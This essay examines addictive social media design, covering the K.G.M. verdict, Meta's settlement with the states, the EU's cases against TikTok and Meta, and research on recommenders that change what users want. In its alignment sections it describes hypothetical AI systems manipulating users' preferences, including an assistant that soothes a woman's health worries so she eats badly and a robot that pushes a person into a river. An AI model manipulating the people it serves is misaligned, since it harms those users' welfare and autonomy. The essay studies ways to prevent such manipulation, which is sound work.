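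The documents are better evidence of what TikTok was trying to do. Its staff treated habit as a step toward retention, much as the designed-habit view predicts. KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that by spring 2020, TikTok had estimated in an internal presentation that at least 95% of smartphone users under 17 opened the app every month, and had concluded that it had "hit a ceiling" among young people. This gave staff a reason to concentrate on existing users, since TikTok could now grow in this age group only by getting them to use the app more.

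Other messages concern a feature that reminds people how long they have been watching. Texas Public Radio reported that company officials did not expect it to reduce screen time and described the feature's aim as "improving public trust". TikTok replied that Kentucky had cherry-picked misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context, and pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits. A few sentences from a long memo can mislead, and officials who doubted one version of the reminder may have improved it later.

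The Indian Express reported in *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* that an internal Meta document from a trial in Los Angeles showed only 1.1% of teenage users had turned on the company's daily time limit. By contrast, most adults in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits after the researchers guided them through the settings. Teenagers may want limits less than those volunteers did, or many may never have found the setting. Meta could see from its own figures that very few teenagers used a tool it presented as a protection.

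### What the Los Angeles jury decided

The plaintiff in that trial, a young woman whom court papers call K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram at an early age and had suffered depression and anxiety as a result. Her lawsuit was the first in the United States over social media addiction to reach a jury. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google negligent.

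The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contains the seven questions that jurors answered about Google's service. In shortened form, they were:

1. Was YouTube negligent in its design or operation?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did YouTube know, or should it have known, that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous to minors?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
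5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

Jurors answered yes to every question about both companies, by ten votes to two each time, Good Morning America reported.

None of the seven questions is about a particular feature. One juror could have answered yes because of autoplay and another because of the ranking, so the verdict doesn't show how much the recommender contributed. The court also didn't ask whether K.G.M. was addicted, had formed a habit or had come to want different things. A "substantial factor" doesn't have to be the main cause, and a jury can find that a company "should have known" about a danger even if the company never looked into it.

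The damages are slightly better evidence of what the companies knew. According to MLex, the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Meta has to pay 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google 30%, or $1.8 million. These shares divide the blame for one woman's injuries and don't measure how habit-forming each app is.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of its minor users, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), which quotes the ruling. The centre represents K.G.M. Kuhl also found evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of minors' safety. Both companies said they would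 appeal.

If the verdict survives, it will support the claim that the companies made design choices despite risks to minors that they knew or should have known about. It can't show that ranking changed what users as a group want, because the jury had to decide what harmed one person. Nobody can observe what K.G.M. would have been like without the apps. She might have become depressed anyway and used them more because of it. Experts can use her history to judge which explanation is more likely, but a randomised experiment would give much firmer evidence about users in general.

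### A defective product or an editor's choice

Meta and Google argued both before and after the trial that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them. This 1996 federal law generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects a publisher's right to carry lawful speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

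These defences rest on a comparison between a feed and a newspaper. An editor picks stories that people will want to read and puts the most gripping one on the front page, and nobody calls the paper defective because a reader can't put it down. If ranking posts is the same kind of choice, a court that treats it as a faulty product is penalising a publisher for selecting speech well. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta also said that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photographs, not from the app's design. On this view, nobody would keep scrolling through an endless feed if the posts were blank.

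Kuhl rejected this. She ruled that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' own design choices and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features caused harm regardless of content. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she noted the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content.

Field experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. Netflix viewers watched less after turning off autoplay, so a design feature can matter even when the recommender stays the same. TikTok users who turned off personalisation also used the app less, so the choice of videos matters too. The comparison with an editor is much more convincing for ranking than for autoplay or a notification during a lesson, because neither of those selects anything for its meaning. The comparison is weaker when the software picks posts only by predicted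 engagement, because an editor usually has some view about what readers ought to know. However, the First Amendment also protects tabloids that choose stories to increase sales.

Critics also complain that the verdict rests on unsettled science. Meta said afterwards that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). It has also argued that social media addiction is not a formally recognised psychiatric condition, and the main diagnostic manuals do not list it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who testified at the trial, distinguishes clinical addiction from problematic use.

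That distinction weakens the case less than it might seem to, because even if problematic use is a self-control problem, a company could be careless about it without making anyone ill. The critics have a stronger argument against treating the verdict as a general finding about teenagers. In Anderson and Wood's survey of adults, only 2% of Instagram users had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. K.G.M. could belong to such a minority, in which case the jury was right about her but the verdict would be weak evidence about most users.

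### The trial that ended after nine days

The next large case might have produced broader evidence because states, not individuals, brought it. On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened their case against Meta in a federal court in Oakland. Relying heavily on internal messages and studies, they said that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the truth. KUNC's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) also reports that Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, accused the states of picking statements and studies out of context. He didn't dispute that some teenagers struggle to manage their time on social media, but he argued that the internal discussions showed Meta was trying to solve the problem.

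That reply deserves weight, because a company that never studied compulsive use would have no embarrassing documents about it. Such research isn't by itself a sign of bad faith. How the company acted afterward matters more, and a full trial could have examined that in detail. But the two sides settled on 26 August, when Mosseri had just begun testifying. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, had testified in the first week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not testify.

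Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years in a settlement with nearly all the states. About $5 billion of this depends on whether rivals accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The company admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury returned no verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has approved the agreement, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

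The size of Meta's settlement with the states is poor evidence that the allegations were true. Early estimates put the possible penalties as high as $1.4 trillion, roughly the value of the company. The guaranteed part of the settlement is about $1.2 billion a year, compared with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta could have preferred to pay that even if it expected to win.

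The settlement requires Meta to limit teenagers' daily use, block most of its apps at night and offer a chronological feed. Before the trial, ARY News' *Meta, 29 states head to court in biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the four states also wanted the judge to order an end to infinite scroll, but the settlement doesn't address it. Personalised recommendations can also continue, as Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* reports. If the ranking itself is what changes users, most of that influence will remain unless a teenager or parent chooses the chronological feed.

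An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and could in principle learn more about what these features do than outside researchers have. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

### "Autopilot mode" and rabbit holes

European regulators have focused more directly on the recommender itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online services to assess the risks they create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can therefore find a breach without proving that an app harmed any particular person.

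On 6 February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission argues that constant new content rewards users, feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". It cites research that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The Commission based its view on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, a review of the scientific literature and interviews with experts. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU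 law, Commission says* (2026).

The Commission's description combines an urge, which fits the exploited-impulse view, with an autopilot, which sounds like habit as psychologists define it. The Commission can argue that TikTok ignored a risk without separating the two. But the indicators it says TikTok disregarded, how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, could each reflect an urge, a habit or simply enjoyment. They could also miss a real increase in use, such as the longer daytime sessions of Americans who took up TikTok.

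In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. This time it referred explicitly to "unhealthy habits" and asked Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). *Press-Release Governance* (2026), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the decision's legal basis contestable and its importance largely strategic and symbolic.

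Neither case has ended. In early September, a Commission spokesman said that both companies could still offer commitments but that neither had offered anything satisfactory, according to Eunews (2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The EP Think Tank (2026) puts TikTok's turnover at more than €30 billion, so its maximum fine would be more than €1.8 billion.

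On 6 November, the Commission issued a further preliminary finding against TikTok, about what the "For You" feed shows people. The more someone engages with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the software recommends, and the Commission thinks this "rabbit hole" can damage mental health. It also objects that the software gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reported.

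The automated accounts that Kaplan and colleagues ran on TikTok support the first part of this finding but fit the second part less well, because the "Not Interested" button worked for them. But scripts press the button every time, while a person upset by a video about weight loss may watch it and the next one to the end before pressing anything. The Commission suggests that TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal altogether. That would remove much of the software's evidence about users' impulses, whether or not the feed has changed what anyone wants.

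## Which changes in users are wrong, and can design prevent them?

Regulators can object to a feed that encourages unhealthy habits without saying what people ought to want, but a designer who hopes to prevent harmful changes in users' preferences has to address that question. What people read and watch changes them all the time, often for the better, so a rule against all change would block much that they value.

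Nina and Tom are invented users. Nina had no interest in opera until her feed showed her an aria, and a year later she goes to the opera every month. Tom watched football clips until his feed showed him furious political rants, and a year later he craves them. Most people would be pleased for Nina and worried about Tom, but it is hard to state a general standard that distinguishes the two changes.

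### Two users with the same scores

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, states the problem formally. Reinforcement learning normally uses one reward function, R, to score every step. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same video can score well under one θ and badly under another, and what the system shows affects the person's next θ. Designers therefore have to choose which θ to use for scoring.

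Suppose a recommender can show Nina an aria on each of ten evenings. An aria scores −1 by her original tastes and +1 once she loves opera, and one aria is enough to convert her. Her usual videos score 0 whatever her tastes. Suppose also that Tom's rants have the same scores, and that neither Nina nor Tom would have changed without the recommender.

| Tastes that do the scoring | Nina, ten arias | Tom, ten rants |
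|---|---|---|
| Those the user started with | −10 | −10 |
| Those the user would have had without the recommender | −10 | −10 |
| Those the user has at each moment | 8 | 8 |
| Those the user ends up with | 10 | 10 |

A recommender trained on long-run clicks in effect uses the third row, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Whichever row designers choose, they have to treat Nina and Tom alike. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own example. When they change only the story and keep the mathematics, an influence that had seemed sinister starts to look desirable. Designers need information from outside the scores to tell the two cases apart.

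### Old tastes, and the tastes a user would have had anyway

If the system judges everything by users' initial preferences, Nina never hears an aria. Tom is safe from the rants, but only because he joined before he liked them. If he had already craved them when he opened his account, the system would have kept supplying them. If he then calmed down by chance, the policy that best satisfied his initial preferences would make him crave them again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking users again every year wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since a man whose feed has kept him angry may again say he wants angry videos.

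Serving a person's initial preferences can even destroy those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although a poet's life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. The assistant has still done well by the standard of his initial preferences.

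Comparing users with how they would have turned out without the recommender leaves more room for growth. This standard allows the feed to show Nina opera if her choir would have led her to it anyway. But if the feed was her only route to opera, the standard counts against showing her arias for that reason alone. It may also allow the feed to show Tom the rants, because his friends might have drawn him into the same politics.

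Someone also has to estimate how the user's life would have gone without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed as a substitute in their simulation with tastes on a circle. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Their main objection is that neither this standard nor the one based on initial preferences accounts for whether the user welcomes the change.

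### What people want to want

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Ashton and Franklin distinguish a "guilty pleasure", which a person enjoys but wishes they didn't, from a "righteous pleasure", which they are glad to enjoy. Likewise, someone may hate exercise and wish they didn't. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how their tastes change, and they generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning or trying things but object to changes that somebody else engineers.

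Designers can use this to distinguish the two users. If Nina had always wished she understood opera, the arias helped her become someone she wanted to be. Tom's feed has moved him away from the person he wants to be if he watches the rants as a guilty pleasure.

Often, though, there is no meta-preference to consult. Nina may never have thought about opera before she heard the aria. Tom may have had a meta-preference to get angrier, because he felt too complacent about politics, but he may not have foreseen what several hours of rants a week would do to him.

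Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should tell users how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. That would require a forecast for each person, whereas most field experiments can only estimate average effects on large groups. They also suggest showing users the preferences the software has inferred, which would be easier to do. Someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then reply that they were not really her taste.

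They concede that a recommender could get around this by changing users' meta-preferences. They expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences, since a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change that wish, and nobody knows how easily a recommender could do the same.

### When the user approves afterwards

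People often understand an experience better once they have had it, which is a reason to judge a change by whether they later endorse it. Nina is glad that she discovered opera. If Tom looks back with regret, that is good evidence that the change was bad for him. But if the rants have also taught him that calm people are fools, he will approve of what he has become, and his approval will come from the same process it is supposed to judge.

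Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her health worries works better than urging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. Rewarding final approval gives a system a stronger incentive to change people than rewarding engagement does. In their example of the man who dislikes conspiracy theories, a system rewarded moment by moment benefits from converting him only over three or more steps, while a system rewarded for his final verdict benefits after a single step.

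Designers could ask Tom at a better time, perhaps after he had spent a month away from the app and seen a record of its recommendations. His approval would then count for more, unless the rants had changed him permanently. Regret would be more trustworthy than approval, because a system that benefits from users' approval has no incentive to make them feel regret.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as happy with its policy as with doing nothing. The arias fail this test because the original Nina scores them at −10 and doing nothing at 0. In many of the paper's examples, only doing nothing passes. The paper compares eight objectives and concludes that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

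Of the four standards, meta-preferences come closest to explaining the difference between Nina and Tom, and later endorsement can serve as a check on them. A designer could accept a change if the person would have agreed to it beforehand and still approves of it away from the feed. Tom's change fails this test if he would have refused it at the start, even if he is happy with it now. If Nina had no view about opera beforehand, the test doesn't settle her case, and someone would still have to judge whether the feed introduced her to opera or manipulated her into liking it.

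### Ranking by what people say they want

Designers can act before settling all of these questions. But most proposed remedies target one cause of harm, so whether they help depends on which view of feeds is right.

If feeds exploit impulses, one remedy is to ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

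Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological one (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Readers said they wanted the engagement-based feed's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but its political tweets less (−0.18). We would expect this if the ranking had learned reactions to politics that people don't endorse.

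The researchers then picked the ten tweets each reader most wanted from the roughly 20 that reader had judged. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed, almost entirely because it left out opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the selection did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

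This complicates the earlier finding from Facebook, where people asked to reflect showed no bias towards friends of their own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side. But they chose from a pool of only twenty tweets, about half of which came from the engagement ranking.

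Nobody scrolled through the reranked feed, so the experiment can't show how much engagement a platform would lose by using it. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed, which suggests that dropping engagement-based ranking would reduce engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a theoretical and numerical study, gives a reason to think part of that loss could be small. A recommender shows several items at once, so it can put a risky suggestion that a user might love next to popular ones. If it shows Nina one aria among nine comedy clips and she ignores it, the platform loses little short-term engagement.

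In WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, researchers describe working with Meta on an experiment that makes Facebook's ranking respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. Such a trial can measure the trade-off directly, though volunteers may be unusually willing to give feedback.

Ranking by stated preferences helps only if people's answers differ from their behaviour. If the demand view is right, the answers and clicks should mostly agree, and the feed will hardly change. If the feed has already changed what people want, this remedy may entrench the change, because Tom will ask for more rants when asked what he would like to see.

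### Limits and interruptions

Other remedies help people stop without changing the ranking. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, time limits that volunteers set for themselves cut their use by 16%, which is also a loss for the platforms. Most companies offer gentler tools, such as reminders that people can dismiss.

In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) compared a reminder to take a break with two kinds of friction, small obstacles that make scrolling less comfortable. For a week, 104 Android users in the United States and Britain used TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts with a tracking app on their phones. After every 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling, the tracking app chose one of three interventions at random: a pop-up suggesting a break, modelled on TikTok's and Instagram's own reminders; dark spots that gradually covered more of the screen; or vibrations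 that grew stronger and more frequent. The spots and vibrations took three and a half minutes to reach full strength.

People stopped scrolling soonest after the pop-up, with a median of 7 seconds, compared with 28 for the vibrations and 56 for the spots. But ratings of the pop-up were noticeably lower among people who took more than about a minute to stop, while ratings of the spots stayed steady among people who took up to nearly three minutes. After about 14% of the interrupted sessions, people were scrolling again within five minutes.

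These times make reminders look more effective than TikTok's officials expected theirs to be, but every session that reached 15 minutes got an intervention, so nobody knows how soon people would have stopped without one. Participants also earned 50 pence for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only after they stopped. A pop-up makes it immediately obvious that they can stop and get paid, whereas a few faint spots may go unnoticed. The study therefore doesn't show how much scrolling any of the three interventions prevented, or what they would cost a platform.

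Meinhardt and colleagues suggest giving people with poor self-control the more explicit prompt, a pop-up instead of vibrations. People with low self-control did stop sooner with the pop-up, while those with high self-control stopped about equally fast with either. But the gap between the two prompts was largest among the least impulsive people, who tend to have high self-control, so the case for tailoring is weak so far. The researchers also advise regulators to look at results for vulnerable users separately, because a tool can work on average and still fail the people who most need it.

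Interruptions work best if the exploited-impulse view is right, because they give people a moment to decide whether to go on. They do less to change a habit of opening the app, because they appear 15 minutes after someone opens it. Someone who now really wants the videos will dismiss them. Interruptions can also backfire when the recommender learns from how people respond, which probably happened when clips telling Chinese viewers to go to sleep kept them up later.

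### Removing the reward for changing users

None of these remedies removes a recommender's incentive to change its users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove it by training the system on a path-specific objective, which counts only clicks that don't depend on a change in the user's interests.

They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what a good state for it would be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Users' interests and opinions fit this description. The method then has four steps:

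1. Designers separate the delicate part, Z, from everything else the system affects, S. For a news site, Z might be readers' interests and S the number of readers who return.
2. They choose a default policy, such as recommending at random, and forecast how Z would develop under it.
3. For each possible recommendation, they estimate the future reward, letting S respond to the recommendation but keeping Z on its forecast course.
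4. They train the system to choose the recommendation with the highest estimate.

In the earlier example of two videos, an ordinary long-horizon system chose the one that sparked a new interest, by 635 seconds to 600. If designers hold the user's interests fixed, that video is worth only 50 seconds a night, or 500 in total, so the system shows the other one.

The system can still adapt to changes it didn't try to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the robot plans as if the person will stay there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path. Similarly,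 a recommender could adapt to Nina's new interest in opera if her choir led to that interest.

The researchers tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They applied it to the score used to choose which copies of the recommender survive, because that selection had revealed the incentive to change readers. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

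But the drift didn't stop, because on this site even random recommendations change readers. Path-specific training removes the incentive to change users but, unlike penalised training, doesn't discourage the change itself. It is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political views might be fairly stable, because people meet influences from many directions. But they also note that if the videos Tom finds most interesting today happen to radicalise him, the system will show them simply because he likes them.

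The method also needs a forecast of how users' interests would develop, and experiments alone can't supply one for effects that unfold over several steps. Designers therefore have to rely on a model of how people change, which has all the weaknesses of the simulations. Choosing the default policy also means choosing between disputed standards. Designers who freeze a user's present interests are judging by initial preferences, while those who forecast interests under a random feed are judging, roughly, by what the user's interests would be without the recommender. Ashton and Franklin object that neither standard shows whether the user would have welcomed the change.

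Nobody has reported how much engagement a real platform loses by using path-specific training. The loss should depend on how far the optimizer view is right, meaning how much of a recommender's engagement comes from changing people. If almost none does, the method will lose little engagement but also make little difference. A ranker like X's scores each post by immediate responses, so its training contains little of the incentive to change people that the method removes. That incentive could still enter when product teams test versions and choose between them, so they would have to apply a similar correction to those tests.

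### Controls that users operate themselves

Users could also decide for themselves which changes to resist, if the software let them. TikTok's "Not Interested" button and keyword filters are meant for this. In their audit, Kaplan and colleagues tested the button, but not the filters, on cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic.

An account that sought out betting ended up with a feed that was 44.5% betting, the same share as for cooking. For an account that skipped everything, the betting share was 1.5%. When copies of the accounts began rejecting their topic, pressing the button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs.

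The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching their old topic again. They counted a relapse if an account that did this received significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting them. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. Sports betting returned least often, in 2 of 5 runs after skipping and 1 of 5 after using the button.

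So the button does change the feed, and its effect sometimes lasts after the account's behaviour changes. But each account rejected its topic for 200 videos in a row, which few people would do. Some real users report that the button doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that they could be right by their own standards, because a statistically significant drop may still leave far more of a topic than they want. The audit also can't show how much the button reduces engagement, because the accounts were run by scripts, which don't get bored or leave.

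Controls of this kind can help on any of the four views, provided that people know what they want to avoid and can act on it. They do nothing for Tom while he approves of his taste for rants. They work better for guilty pleasures, but a relapse can undo them. A man who is trying to give up betting may reject betting videos for weeks and then watch a few late one night. The software can treat this as renewed interest, when it may only be a lapse. If his earlier request stayed in force until he cancelled it in the settings, watching a video would not be enough to override it.
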